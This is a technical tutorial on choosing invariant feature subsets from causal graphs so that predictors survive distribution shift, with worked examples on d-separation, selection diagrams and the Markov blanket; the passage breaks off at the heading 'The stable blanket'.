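# Choosing features from a causal graph so that a predictor survives distribution shift

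## Distribution shift, causal graphs and conditional independence

In supervised learning, a program fits a rule that estimates one variable, the label ($Y$), from other variables, the features ($X$). The source domain is the setting that supplies the labelled examples, and the target domain is the setting where the rule is later used, such as a different hospital, country or year. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of features and label, $P(X, Y)$, differs between the two domains. A rule that fits the source domain perfectly can then predict poorly in the target domain, and more source data will not fix this. One response is to use only a set of features whose relationship to the label is the same in both domains. A causal graph, a diagram showing which variables directly influence which others, can help choose that set without labelled examples from the target domain.

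*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of cows and grass. Most photographs of cows have grass in them, so a network that detects grass will label most of them correctly but fail when the cow is standing on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured the problem in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* using camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. They trained a classifier on 15 classes of animal at ten locations in the American Southwest. It got 19% of new images from those locations wrong, and 41% of images from nine other locations in the same region. The mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. The background is therefore unlikely to explain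 the whole gap. Lighting, camera type and camera angle also vary between locations.

The right remedy for a drop in accuracy depends on its cause, which cannot be inferred from the size of the drop. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a sepsis prediction model built at one hospital fails at another. The input data look different at the new site, so investigators try a standard correction, which gives more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones. It barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitors that produce different readings for the same patient. The correct fix is to calibrate the measurements. To identify that fix, the investigators needed to know how the readings were produced, because comparing the two input distributions would not have been enough.

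### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A structural causal model puts that kind of knowledge into mathematical form. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, define it as a collection of assignments, one for each variable:

$$V_i := f_i(\text{parents of } V_i,\ \varepsilon_i)$$

The parents of a variable are its direct causes among the other variables in the model. The noise term $\varepsilon_i$ stands for everything else that affects $V_i$, and the noise terms of different variables are independent. The model's graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable it directly causes. If following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A variable's children are the variables its outgoing arrows point to, and its descendants are its children, their children and so on.

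Butler and colleagues give the medical example smoking → lung cancer → weight loss. Smoking is a parent of lung cancer, weight loss is a child of lung cancer, and both lung cancer and weight loss are descendants of smoking. The arrows show which variables an intervention would affect. Forcing a person's smoking to change would change their probability of lung cancer, but forcing their weight to change would not.

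Together the assignments determine the joint distribution, which splits into one factor per variable:

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_p) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{parents of } v_i)$$

Each factor is a mechanism, the process that generates a variable from its direct causes. Reading the formula causally adds the assumption that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. Pfister and colleagues cite versions of this idea from 1921 and 1944, and list invariance, autonomy and modularity among its names.

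An intervention is a change of this sort, because it replaces the assignment of a variable and leaves the rest of the model alone. An experimenter may set the variable to a chosen value, which removes every arrow into it, or the change may be milder, as when a new guideline leads doctors to prescribe a drug somewhat earlier. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, allow both kinds, as well as interventions on several variables at once. They also treat unintended differences as interventions, such as which laboratory took the measurements. This broad definition lets a theory of interventions serve as a theory of distribution shift.

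Age, occupational hazards and socio-economic status confound the relationship between smoking and lung cancer, but a data set may record none of them. Smoking and lung cancer then have a hidden common cause, which the graph of the recorded variables shows as a two-headed arrow, smoking ↔ lung cancer. The general procedure for producing such a graph is latent projection, which Xiang (2026) describes in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*. It deletes the hidden variables, draws $A \to B$ wherever the original graph has a directed path from $A$ to $B$ whose intermediate variables, if any, are all hidden, and draws $A \leftrightarrow B$ wherever a hidden variable has such paths to both $A$ and $B$.

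### Reading independence off a graph

Two variables are independent if knowing one does not improve a guess about the other. They are conditionally independent given a set of variables if the same holds among cases that agree on every variable in the set. A causal graph implies some conditional independences regardless of the particular functions and noise, and d-separation is the rule for finding them. To apply it, we check each intermediate variable $M$ on the paths between two variables, where a path may run with or against the arrows.

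| Pattern | Arrows | Ignoring $M$ | Given $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | $A \to M \to B$ | dependent | independent |
| Fork | $A \leftarrow M \to B$ | dependent | independent |
| Collider | $A \to M \leftarrow B$ | independent | dependent |

("Dependent" here means that the graph permits dependence, which is the normal case.)

*D-separation for applied researchers* (Hartwig, Feeney and Davies, 2025) illustrates the chain with nutrition → height → playing basketball. Good nutrition makes a person taller and so more likely to play, but among people of the same height, nutrition and playing are independent. A dementia example from Butler and colleagues contains a fork. Brain degeneration raises the level of a biomarker and also makes a prescription of the drug donepezil more likely. Patients with a high biomarker level therefore hold prescriptions more often, although neither affects the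 other. Among patients with equal degeneration, the association disappears.

In a collider, two variables cause a third, and conditioning on the third can make the two causes dependent even if they are otherwise independent. Hartwig and colleagues illustrate this with two fair coins and the total number of heads. The coins are independent, so the second has probability 1/2 of showing heads whatever the first shows. But among tosses with exactly one head, the coins must show opposite faces, so each result determines the other even though neither coin influences the other.

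Conditioning on a descendant of a collider also makes the collider's causes dependent, though usually more weakly than conditioning on the collider itself. Suppose we learn only that the total number of heads from the two coins was at least one. Three equally likely outcomes remain: both heads, heads then tails, and tails then heads. If the first coin shows tails, the second must show heads, but if the first shows heads, the second still has probability 1/2 of showing heads.

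Conditioning can also happen without the analyst choosing it, when the data include only some of the cases. Butler and colleagues describe a model of readmission for heart failure at a hospital with strict admission criteria. They assume that severe asthma and heart failure are independent in the general population, but either can put a person in hospital. Admitted patients without asthma are therefore more likely to have serious heart failure, which makes asthma look protective. A hospital with looser criteria would have a different association between the two diseases in its data, even though the biology of both is the same.

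The full rule combines the three patterns. A set $S$ blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in $S$;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in $S$.

$S$ d-separates $A$ from $B$ if it blocks every path between them. The same rule applies to graphs with two-headed arrows, where both ends count as arrowheads when identifying colliders. This extension is called m-separation.

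Two assumptions connect the graph with data. Under the Markov assumption, every d-separation in the graph is a conditional independence in the distribution. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the distribution has no other conditional independences. Neither assumption ensures that the graph is correct. Hartwig and colleagues stress that d-separation only shows what a given graph implies, and that whether a graph is correct for any real situation is nearly always open to debate.

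### The domain as a node in the graph

The same rule applies to distribution shift once we add a domain node $C$ to the graph. This node indicates which domain a case comes from, and it has an arrow into every variable whose mechanism may differ between domains, called a shifted variable. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) count a mechanism as shifted if its function $f_i$ changes, its noise distribution changes, or both. A causal graph with shifts marked this way is a selection diagram. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019) use a different notation, giving each changing mechanism its own node, whereas Kostin and colleagues use one node that points to all of them.

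An arrow out of $C$ is a weak assumption because it only allows a mechanism to differ between domains, whereas a missing arrow means that the mechanism is the same in every domain. There are also assumptions about $C$ itself. Magliacane and colleagues require that no variable in the system causes the domain, and that no hidden variable causes both the domain and something in the system. Butler and colleagues treat the domain as an index with no probability distribution over its values.

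In Butler and colleagues' lung cancer graph, the domain is a screening policy. They draw a single arrow from the policy to weight loss because wider screening would find some patients earlier, when fewer of them have lost weight. This choice is debatable, and the graph's implications depend on choices like it. If the label is a recorded diagnosis rather than the disease itself, wider screening also changes who receives the label, and the policy would need an arrow into $Y$ as well.

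A set $S$ of features is invariant if $P(Y \mid S)$ is the same in every domain under consideration. Among cases with the same values of the features in $S$, each label then occurs in the same proportion in the source domain as in the target domain, though such cases may be common in one domain and rare in the other. Pfister and colleagues use a slightly weaker condition, that the average of $Y$ among such cases be the same. Under the Markov assumption, $S$ is invariant if it d-separates $C$ from $Y$, so the graph can be used to choose features.

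The donepezil case shows how invariance can fail. In clinics that prescribe the drug only when symptoms are advanced, a prescription is a strong sign that severe dementia will follow within two years. It is a much weaker sign in clinics that prescribe at the first symptoms. So $P(\text{severe dementia} \mid \text{prescription})$ depends on the clinic, whereas Butler and colleagues expect the relationship between the biomarker and severe dementia to be the same in both kinds of clinic. Pen marks on skin raise a similar difficulty, since doctors differ in how readily they mark a suspicious mole. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* cites a dermatology study in which such marks raised neural networks' melanoma scores for benign moles and so increased the rate of false alarms.

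### Covariate shift and label shift

Two simple kinds of shift have names of their own. With all the features drawn as a single node $X$, their graphs are:

- covariate shift: $C \to X \to Y$
- label shift: $C \to Y \to X$

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. This happens when a model is trained on younger patients and then used on older ones, provided that risk depends on age and the other features in the same way for everyone. Under label shift, the distribution of the label changes but $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the features, as diseases cause symptoms.

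$P(Y \mid X)$ can change between domains even when $P(X \mid Y)$ does not, because it also depends on $P(Y)$. Suppose that in every domain, 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a certain symptom. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, a patient with the symptom is ill with probability 0.9. In a population where 1% are ill, that probability is $0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099)$, or about 0.08.

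It therefore matters whether a task is to predict an effect from its causes or a cause from its effects. For images, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. A radiologist's outline of a tumour on a scan would change, so the image causes the label. A biopsy result would not change, and in that case the disease it identifies causes the image.

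Each graph implies a statistical pattern, but observing that pattern is not enough to identify the graph. Butler and colleagues point out that several causal structures can produce covariate shift. Many real shifts fit neither graph. If the domain changes the distribution of a hidden common cause of features and label, for example, then $P(X)$, $P(Y)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ can all change, even though $X$ and $Y$ respond to that cause as before.

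### A running example

A graph with one cause and two effects of the label, only one of them shifted, is small enough to work through by hand:

$$X_1 \to Y, \qquad Y \to X_2, \qquad Y \to X_3, \qquad C \to X_2$$

Its assignments are linear:

$$
\begin{aligned}
X_1 &:= \varepsilon_1 \\
Y &:= X_1 + \varepsilon_Y \\
X_2 &:= Y + c + \varepsilon_2 \\
X_3 &:= Y + \varepsilon_3
\end{aligned}
$$

The four noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The constant $c$ is 0 in the source domain and may take any value in the target domain. For a given value of $Y$, then, $X_2$ has mean $Y$ in the source domain and mean $Y + c$ in the target domain, with variance 1 in both. The other three assignments are the same in every domain, and there are no hidden common causes. In the lung cancer case, $X_1$ would be smoking, $Y$ the disease, $X_2$ weight loss, and $X_3$ another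 symptom that the screening policy does not affect. The model adapts a toy example by Pfister and colleagues, whose printed equations also have the intervention entering $X_3$.

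## Reading invariant feature subsets off a known graph

### The separation criterion

Let the domain node $C$ equal 0 in the source domain and 1 in the target domain, and let $S$ be any set of features. If $S$ d-separates $C$ from $Y$ in the causal graph, then

$$P(Y \mid S, C=0) = P(Y \mid S, C=1)$$

and so $S$ is invariant. A model of $P(Y \mid S)$ learned from labelled source data is then also correct in the target domain, even though the target domain has supplied no labels.

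To prove this, we can toss a coin for each case to decide which domain to draw it from. This makes $C$ a random variable without changing the distribution within either domain. The coin is the only cause of $C$, and $C$ has an arrow into every variable whose mechanism differs between domains, so a single structural causal model generates the pooled cases. Under the Markov assumption, if $S$ d-separates $C$ and $Y$, then $Y$ is independent of $C$ given $S$, which is what the equation states.

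Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines gave this condition in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), with a policy variable in place of the domain node. Magliacane and colleagues call it a "trivial observation" and say their own contribution is finding such sets when the graph is unknown.

The equation applies only to values of $S$ that occur in both domains. If no source patient is over 80, the source data contain no information about $P(Y \mid S)$ for patients aged 85, and a model has to extrapolate. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) avoid this problem in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* by assuming that the label depends linearly on $S$, so a line fitted over one range also holds over another. Small samples cause problems even where the ranges overlap. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) warn in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that a fit to limited data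 may favour a simple function that is accurate where source cases are common but poor where target cases are common.

### From the graph to a subset

The criterion leads to a procedure that Subbaswamy and colleagues call graph pruning:

1. Draw the causal graph of the label and the features.
2. Add $C$, with an arrow into every shifted variable.
3. List the subsets of the features, including the empty set.
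4. Keep the subsets that d-separate $C$ from $Y$.
5. Fit a predictor to source data for each subset that remains, and choose the one with the lowest error on source cases held back from the fitting.

Only step 5 uses data. With $p$ features there are $2^p$ subsets, more than a million for 20 features, so checking them all is practical only for small graphs. (The Markov blanket offers a shortcut.)

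The running graph has three features, and so eight feature subsets. The only path between the domain and the label is $C \to X_2 \leftarrow Y$. $X_2$ is a collider on this path and has no descendants, so the path is blocked unless $S$ contains $X_2$. The table gives the best source predictor for each subset and its mean squared error in both domains, calculated from the normal distributions in the example.

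| Subset | Invariant | Source predictor | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\emptyset$ | yes | $0$ | $2$ | $2$ |
| $\{X_1\}$ | yes | $X_1$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| $\{X_3\}$ | yes | $\tfrac{2}{3}X_3$ | $\tfrac{2}{3}$ | $\tfrac{2}{3}$ |
| $\{X_1, X_3\}$ | yes | $\tfrac{1}{2}(X_1+X_3)$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}$ |
| $\{X_2\}$ | no | $\tfrac{2}{3}X_2$ | $\tfrac{2}{3}$ | $\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{4}{9}c^2$ |
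| $\{X_1, X_2\}$ | no | $\tfrac{1}{2}(X_1+X_2)$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}c^2$ |
| $\{X_2, X_3\}$ | no | $\tfrac{2}{5}(X_2+X_3)$ | $\tfrac{2}{5}$ | $\tfrac{2}{5}+\tfrac{4}{25}c^2$ |
| $\{X_1, X_2, X_3\}$ | no | $\tfrac{1}{3}(X_1+X_2+X_3)$ | $\tfrac{1}{3}$ | $\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{9}c^2$ |

Step 5 selects $\{X_1, X_3\}$, which has an error of 1/2 in both domains. Using all three features lowers the source error to 1/3, but the target error grows without limit as $c$ moves away from 0 and is 4/3 at $c = 3$.

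In the source domain, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are interchangeable because each equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, so no amount of source data could show which to drop. The only reason to drop $X_2$ is the arrow from $C$, which comes from knowing how the domains differ.

Pooling several source domains with different values of $c$ would only partly help. Pfister and colleagues work out the case where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the only features. If $c$ has variance $V$ across equally common source domains, least squares on the pooled data gives $X_2$ a coefficient of $1/(2+V)$. With $V = 8$ the coefficient is only 0.1, but a large enough shift can still ruin the predictions.

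### Three blood-cell measurements and a drug

Magliacane and colleagues motivate their work with a hypothetical experiment on mice. The system has three variables, for example the concentrations of different blood cells. The source data contain all three for untreated mice. The target data come from mice that received a drug, and the middle variable is missing, so this is the label. The graph is

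$$X_1 \to Y \to X_3, \qquad C \to X_1, \qquad C \to X_3$$

where $C$ indicates the drug. The effect of $X_1$ on $Y$ is about as strong as that of $Y$ on $X_3$, but considerably noisier.

Ordinary feature selection compares subsets by their accuracy on source data. It ranks $\{X_3\}$ above $\{X_1\}$ because $X_3$ follows $Y$ more closely, and it also ranks $\{X_1, X_3\}$ above $\{X_1\}$. Every source mouse is untreated, so these comparisons can't reveal that the drug moves $X_3$ directly. Suppose the drug adds ten units to $X_3$ with no matching change in $Y$. A predictor that takes its estimate of $Y$ almost directly from $X_3$ will then be wrong by nearly ten units for treated mice, however many untreated mice it was trained on.

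$S$ must include $X_1$ to block $C \to X_1 \to Y$ and exclude $X_3$ to keep $C \to X_3 \leftarrow Y$ blocked. Of the four subsets, only $\{X_1\}$ meets both conditions. The empty set fails because the drug changes $X_1$ and, through it, the distribution of $Y$. Using $\{X_1\}$ sacrifices some accuracy on untreated mice, but the predictions remain valid for treated ones.

A related test checks the paths between the features and the label. In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) mark individual arrows as unstable, which can record that one cause's effect has changed while the others have not. Their theorem counts $P(Y \mid S)$ as stable if the label's mechanism is stable and no unblocked path from $S$ to $Y$ contains an unstable arrow. Taken literally, this would accept the empty set in the mouse example, because with no features there are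 no paths to check. Checking the paths from $C$ avoids that mistake.

### What the error guarantee covers

Magliacane and colleagues split the cost of using a subset into two parts. For squared error, the best predictor from $S$ in the source domain is the average label among cases with the same feature values, $\hat Y^0_S = E(Y \mid S, C=0)$. Its counterpart in the target domain is $\hat Y^1_S = E(Y \mid S, C=1)$. Write $\hat Y^1_{\text{all}}$ for the best target predictor from all the features. Then

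$$\underbrace{\hat Y^1_{\text{all}} - \hat Y^0_S}_{\text{total bias}} = \underbrace{(\hat Y^1_S - \hat Y^0_S)}_{\text{transfer bias}} + \underbrace{(\hat Y^1_{\text{all}} - \hat Y^1_S)}_{\text{incomplete information bias}}$$

Transfer bias comes from applying a source relationship that has changed, while incomplete information bias comes from leaving out useful features. An invariant subset has no transfer bias, so its only disadvantage is the information lost with the features it leaves out.

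In the running example, the full feature set loses no information but has a transfer bias of $-c/3$, which adds $c^2/9$ to the mean squared error. The subset $\{X_1, X_3\}$ has no transfer bias, but omitting $X_2$ adds $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$ to the error. Dropping $X_2$ therefore reduces the error when $c^2/9 > 1/6$, that is, when $|c|$ is more than about 1.22. For smaller shifts it increases the error, and Magliacane and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring transfer bias is sometimes the better choice. The information loss is fixed in this example, whereas the transfer bias has no upper limit.

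They also derive an upper bound on the lowest achievable target error, without needing target labels. Adding features to $S$ cannot raise this error, so it is at most the target error of the predictor from $S$. When $S$ is invariant, they equate that predictor's target error with its source error, which can be estimated from labelled source data.

That last step needs a condition they do not state, because invariance fixes how uncertain the label is at each value of $S$, but the average error also depends on how common each value is. Suppose a disease affects 1% of young people and 50% of old people in both domains, and age is the only feature. Predicting these probabilities is optimal in both domains and gives an average squared error of 0.0099 for the young and 0.25 for the old. If 90% of the source population and 10% of the target population are young, the overall average error is about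 0.034 in the source domain and 0.226 in the target domain.

The two errors are equal if $S$ has the same distribution in both domains, or if the label is equally uncertain at every value of $S$, as in the running example. Otherwise, the analyst can use unlabelled target data to correct the estimate, weighting each source error by how common its feature values are in the target domain. This again requires the feature values found in the target domain to occur in the source data.

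### The assumptions and what fails without them

Magliacane and colleagues consider their most important assumption about the domain node to be that no variable in the system causes it. To see why, suppose that doctors in the running example refer patients to the target hospital based on their value of $X_2$. The arrow is then $X_2 \to C$, and the path $Y \to X_2 \to C$ is a chain that only $X_2$ can block. This reverses all eight verdicts in the table, so the subsets that contain $X_2$ become invariant and the others stop being invariant.

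Hidden common causes of the domain and the system are also excluded. They would be most harmful if they affected $Y$, because no feature could block the resulting link between the domain and $Y$. For instance, if wealth affects both which hospital people attend and how ill they are, the hospitals' patients may differ in ways that the recorded features do not capture.

The proof uses the Markov assumption to infer independence in the data from d-separation in the graph, and this assumption fails if the graph omits a relevant connection. Suppose a hidden variable in the mouse example affects both $X_1$ and $Y$. The correct graph then contains the path $C \to X_1 \leftrightarrow Y$, on which $X_1$ is a collider. Conditioning on $X_1$ blocks the original path but opens this one, so $\{X_1\}$ is no longer safe.

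Faithfulness matters less when the graph is known than when it has to be inferred. Without it, a subset that fails the d-separation test on a known graph may still be invariant, because the effects of the domain happen to cancel or a marked mechanism did not change. Pfister and colleagues also note that sets failing the graphical test can still generalize. An analyst who relies on the test then discards a usable feature, so the predictor is less accurate but still valid. When the graph has to be inferred, an accidental independence in the data can be mistaken for a missing arrow.

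Magliacane and colleagues further assume that every conditional independence involving the label in the source domain also holds in the target domain. *Causation, Prediction, and Search* has an example that violates this, in which a battery is connected to a light bulb through a switch. The bulb's state is independent of the battery's charge when the switch is off, because the bulb is dark either way, but depends on it when the switch is on. If the switch is off in the source domain and on in the target domain, and the label is whether the battery is charged, an analyst with only source data could conclude that no arrow joins battery and bulb and that the bulb is therefore a harmless feature. But in the target domain, a dark bulb is strong evidence of a flat battery. A correct graph contains the collider $C \to \text{bulb} \leftarrow \text{battery}$, which rules the bulb out, so this assumption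 too is needed mainly when the graph is unknown.

The assumption works in one direction only, so the target domain may have extra independences. These appear, for example, when an experimenter sets a variable by hand, which cuts it off from its usual causes.

Finally, there must be no arrow from $C$ to $Y$. Magliacane and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but argue that the task seems generally impossible without some such information. The assumption is more plausible when the change is narrowly targeted. In their example, an experiment knocks out a single gene, which as far as biologists know directly changes only that gene's own expression, so the assumption is reasonable when predicting the expression of any other gene. Measuring more variables also helps, because a domain may affect the label through an intermediate variable, and if that variable is not measured, the effect must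 appear in the graph as a direct arrow into $Y$.

Source data cannot show whether the target domain meets these conditions. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues make the same point about their method, which looks for subsets that are invariant across several source domains. A researcher can test whether a subset is invariant across those domains, but must assume that the invariance extends to a new one.

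### Why the label's parents are invariant

The parents of the label $Y$ are always an invariant subset if the data record all of them, no hidden variable affects both the label and another variable, and the label's mechanism is fixed. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) prove this for linear models in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, directly from the label's assignment. In every domain, $Y$ is the same weighted sum of its parents plus noise that has the same distribution and is independent of the parents. The distribution of $Y$ given its parents is therefore the same in every domain, whatever happens to the other variables.

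D-separation gives the result without linearity. Take any path from $C$ to $Y$ and look at its last arrow.

- If the arrow points into $Y$, it comes from a parent. That parent is not a collider on the path, because one of its arrows points away from it, so conditioning on it blocks the path.
- If the arrow points out of $Y$, the path leaves the label through a child. The arrow at the other end points out of $C$, so the two directions must meet at a collider somewhere between. The first collider reached from $Y$ is a descendant of $Y$. Neither it nor any of its descendants can be a parent of $Y$, because that would create a cycle, and so the path stays blocked.

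The set of parents must be complete. Peters and colleagues point out that leaving out a direct cause, or replacing it with an indirect one, may destroy invariance. For example, in the chain nutrition → height → playing basketball, the target domain might be a school with older pupils, who are taller than the source pupils at the same level of nutrition. The probability of playing given height could be the same in both schools, but the probability given nutrition would be higher in the target school.

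Subsets other than the parents are often invariant too. In the running example, the only parent is $X_1$, but the empty set, $\{X_3\}$ and $\{X_1, X_3\}$ are also invariant, and $\{X_1, X_3\}$ gives half the mean squared error of $X_1$ alone. The features to choose for a transferable prediction of the label can therefore differ from those that explain it causally.

Invariance also belongs to whole subsets and not to individual features. Pfister and colleagues note that the union of two sets that pass the test may fail it. The following path, with features $A$, $B$ and $H$, is an example:

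$$C \to A \leftarrow H \to B \leftarrow Y$$

Both $A$ and $B$ are colliders, so using only one of them leaves the path blocked at the other. Using both opens the path, and adding $H$ blocks it again. Screening features one at a time would miss these effects.

If the label's mechanism may shift, the graph contains the edge $C \to Y$. No feature subset can block this edge, not even the full set of parents, because there is no intermediate variable to condition on. Subbaswamy and colleagues list this as a basic limitation of graph pruning. Hidden common causes can also leave the empty set as the only invariant subset, even when the label's mechanism is fixed.

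### Selection diagrams and direct transportability

The graphical treatment of domains grew out of a different problem, applying the result of an experiment to a new population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, introduced selection diagrams for this purpose. They imagine a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results are to guide treatment in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect in both cities at any given age $z$, the effect in New York is

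$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here $do(x)$ means that an experimenter sets the treatment to $x$, and the asterisk marks New York. The formula weights the trial's age-specific results by New York's age distribution.

Now suppose that $z$ is language proficiency, which depends on age but has no effect on the outcome, and that nobody recorded age. The average effect from Los Angeles applies unchanged to New York if the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn languages earlier, but it may not if the difference in proficiency reflects a difference in age. The recorded proficiency could look the same in both situations. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that which mechanism differs cannot be determined from the two distributions alone, so that information has to come from the diagram.

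They call a relation directly transportable if it holds in the target domain without adjustment. They prove that the effect of $x$ among people with a given $z$ is the same in both domains if $z$ d-separates the outcome from the selection nodes once all arrows into $x$ have been removed. In a pure prediction problem there is no treatment to set, so there are no arrows to remove and only the d-separation condition remains. A subset $S$ is therefore invariant if $P(Y \mid S)$ is directly transportable.

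A prediction that is not directly transportable may still be recoverable. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a case that, with the label written as $Y$ and a feature as $F$, has this graph:

$$Z_2 \to Z_1 \to Y \to F, \qquad Z_2 \to F, \qquad C \to Z_1$$

The aim is to predict $Y$ from $F$ alone. $P(Y \mid F)$ changes between domains because the path $C \to Z_1 \to Y$ is open, but the only mechanism that changes is $P(Z_1 \mid Z_2)$. It is enough to measure $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ in the target domain, estimate that one factor again, and combine it with the other factors from the source domain:

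$$P^*(Y, F, Z_1, Z_2) = P(F \mid Z_2, Y)\,P(Y \mid Z_1)\,P(Z_2)\,P^*(Z_1 \mid Z_2)$$

The new $P^*(Y \mid F)$ can be computed from this joint distribution without observing $Y$ or $F$ in the target domain. Unlike an invariant subset, however, this method requires new data from each target domain.

### Causal and anticausal prediction

Label shift can be corrected in a similar way. Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish causal prediction, in which the features cause the label, from anticausal prediction, in which the label causes the features. Recognizing a handwritten digit is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. They consider only one cause and one effect, with no hidden common cause, and assume that the mechanism from cause to effect contains no information about the distribution of the cause, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in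 the other. For example, they expect this independence in the cellular process that splices genetic messages, which may work the same way in species with very different genomes.

When the distribution of the cause changes, the assumption therefore implies covariate shift for causal prediction and label shift for anticausal prediction. Under label shift, with a new label distribution $P'(Y)$, Bayes' rule gives the new prediction:

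$$P'(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P'(Y)}{\sum_y P(X \mid y)\,P'(y)}$$

The earlier symptom calculation used this rule. The rule requires the new proportion of ill people, which a survey might provide, but no new examples of symptoms paired with diagnoses.

Schölkopf and colleagues test their independence assumption indirectly. If it holds, extra unlabelled data should not help predict an effect from its causes (causal prediction), because the distribution of the causes contains no information about the mechanism. Such data may help predict a cause from its effects (anticausal prediction). The team reanalysed published results for a regression method that uses unlabelled data. The method reduced the error in all seven data sets that they classed as anticausal or confounded ($p = 0.0156$), and had little effect in nine that they classed as causal ($p = 0.65$). This fits the hypothesis, but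 the team judged the causal directions themselves, and nine data sets are too few to rule out a modest benefit in causal prediction. The results also concern learning within one domain, so they do not test whether predictions survive a shift.

Causal direction alone does not determine which features are safe. In the running example, $X_3$ is an effect of the label, yet $\{X_3\}$ is invariant because the domain changes neither the distribution of $Y$ nor the mechanism of $X_3$. If the domain also shifted $X_1$, it would change the distribution of $Y$ through the path $C \to X_1 \to Y$, and $\{X_3\}$ would no longer be invariant. The pair $\{X_1, X_3\}$ would still be invariant, because conditioning on $X_1$ blocks the new path.

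D-separation also cannot express some kinds of stability. Schölkopf and colleagues criticize Pearl and Bareinboim's approach for this, citing a mechanism whose function stays the same while its noise changes. Suppose the variance $v$ of $\varepsilon_Y$ in the running example differs between domains. This puts an arrow from $C$ into $Y$, and no subset passes the test. Yet the average of $Y$ given $X_1$ is still $X_1$ in every domain, so the best point prediction from $X_1$ stays the same even though the spread around it changes. The best prediction from $X_1$ and $X_3$ together does change, because it gives $X_3$ a weight of $v/(v+1)$, which is 1/2 when $v = 1$ and 3/4 when $v = 3$.

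## The Markov blanket of the label and its stable part

If there are no hidden variables, the arrows around the label are enough to find an invariant subset of features without checking every subset. This subset predicts at least as well as any other that passes the d-separation test. The construction starts from the label's Markov blanket, the smallest set of features given which the label is independent of all the others.

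### Parents, children and co-parents

Without hidden variables, the blanket consists of the label's parents, its children, and the children's other parents, or co-parents. Yu, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Source Causal Feature Selection*, use a standard network of five variables that shows all three:

$$\text{season} \to \text{sprinkler} \to \text{wet} \to \text{slippery}, \qquad \text{season} \to \text{rain} \to \text{wet}$$

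Let the label be whether the sprinkler ran, and let "wet" and "slippery" describe the pavement. The blanket is then season (a parent), wet (a child) and rain (a co-parent). Rain has no effect on the sprinkler, but it helps to interpret the wet pavement. If the pavement is wet and it has not rained, the sprinkler probably ran. Slipperiness adds no information about the sprinkler once we know whether the pavement is wet.

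D-separation explains why these features are enough. We can see this from how each path from the label $Y$ to a feature outside the blanket starts.

- $Y \leftarrow P$: the parent $P$ is not a collider, because one of its arrows points away from it. Conditioning on $P$ blocks the path.
- $Y \to K \to \dots$: the child $K$ is the middle of a chain, so conditioning on $K$ blocks the path.
- $Y \to K \leftarrow W$: the child $K$ is a collider, so conditioning on it opens the path at that point. But $W$ is a co-parent with an arrow pointing away from it, so conditioning on $W$ blocks the path again.

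Nothing in the blanket is redundant. An arrow connects each parent and child directly to the label, and conditioning on other variables cannot block it. Conditioning on a child also opens the path between the label and the child's other parents, so they must be included too.

Therefore $P(Y \mid \text{blanket}) = P(Y \mid \text{all features})$, so within one distribution the best predictor that uses only the blanket is as accurate as the best predictor that uses all features. For classification, Yu and colleagues state a theorem that the blanket minimizes the Bayes error rate, which is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach with a given set of features.

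### When the blanket is invariant

The blanket separates the label $Y$ from the other features, but it also needs to separate $Y$ from the domain node $C$. If we treat $C$ as another variable in the graph, and it has no arrow into $Y$, then it is in the label's blanket only if it shifts one of the label's children, which makes it a co-parent of that child.

If no child of $Y$ is shifted, the blanket separates $Y$ from $C$ as it does from any other outside variable, so the blanket is invariant. If a child $K$ is shifted, the graph contains $C \to K \leftarrow Y$. Conditioning on $K$ then makes the label depend on the domain, and the blanket fails the test. For example, a wet pavement is good evidence in the source garden that the sprinkler ran, but poor evidence in the target garden if someone hoses down the pavement there every morning.

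A label with no children has no co-parents either, so its blanket is just its parents. Even the full feature set is then invariant, because every path from $C$ reaches the label through a parent. This is the covariate shift case, where invariance doesn't require feature selection.

### The stable blanket

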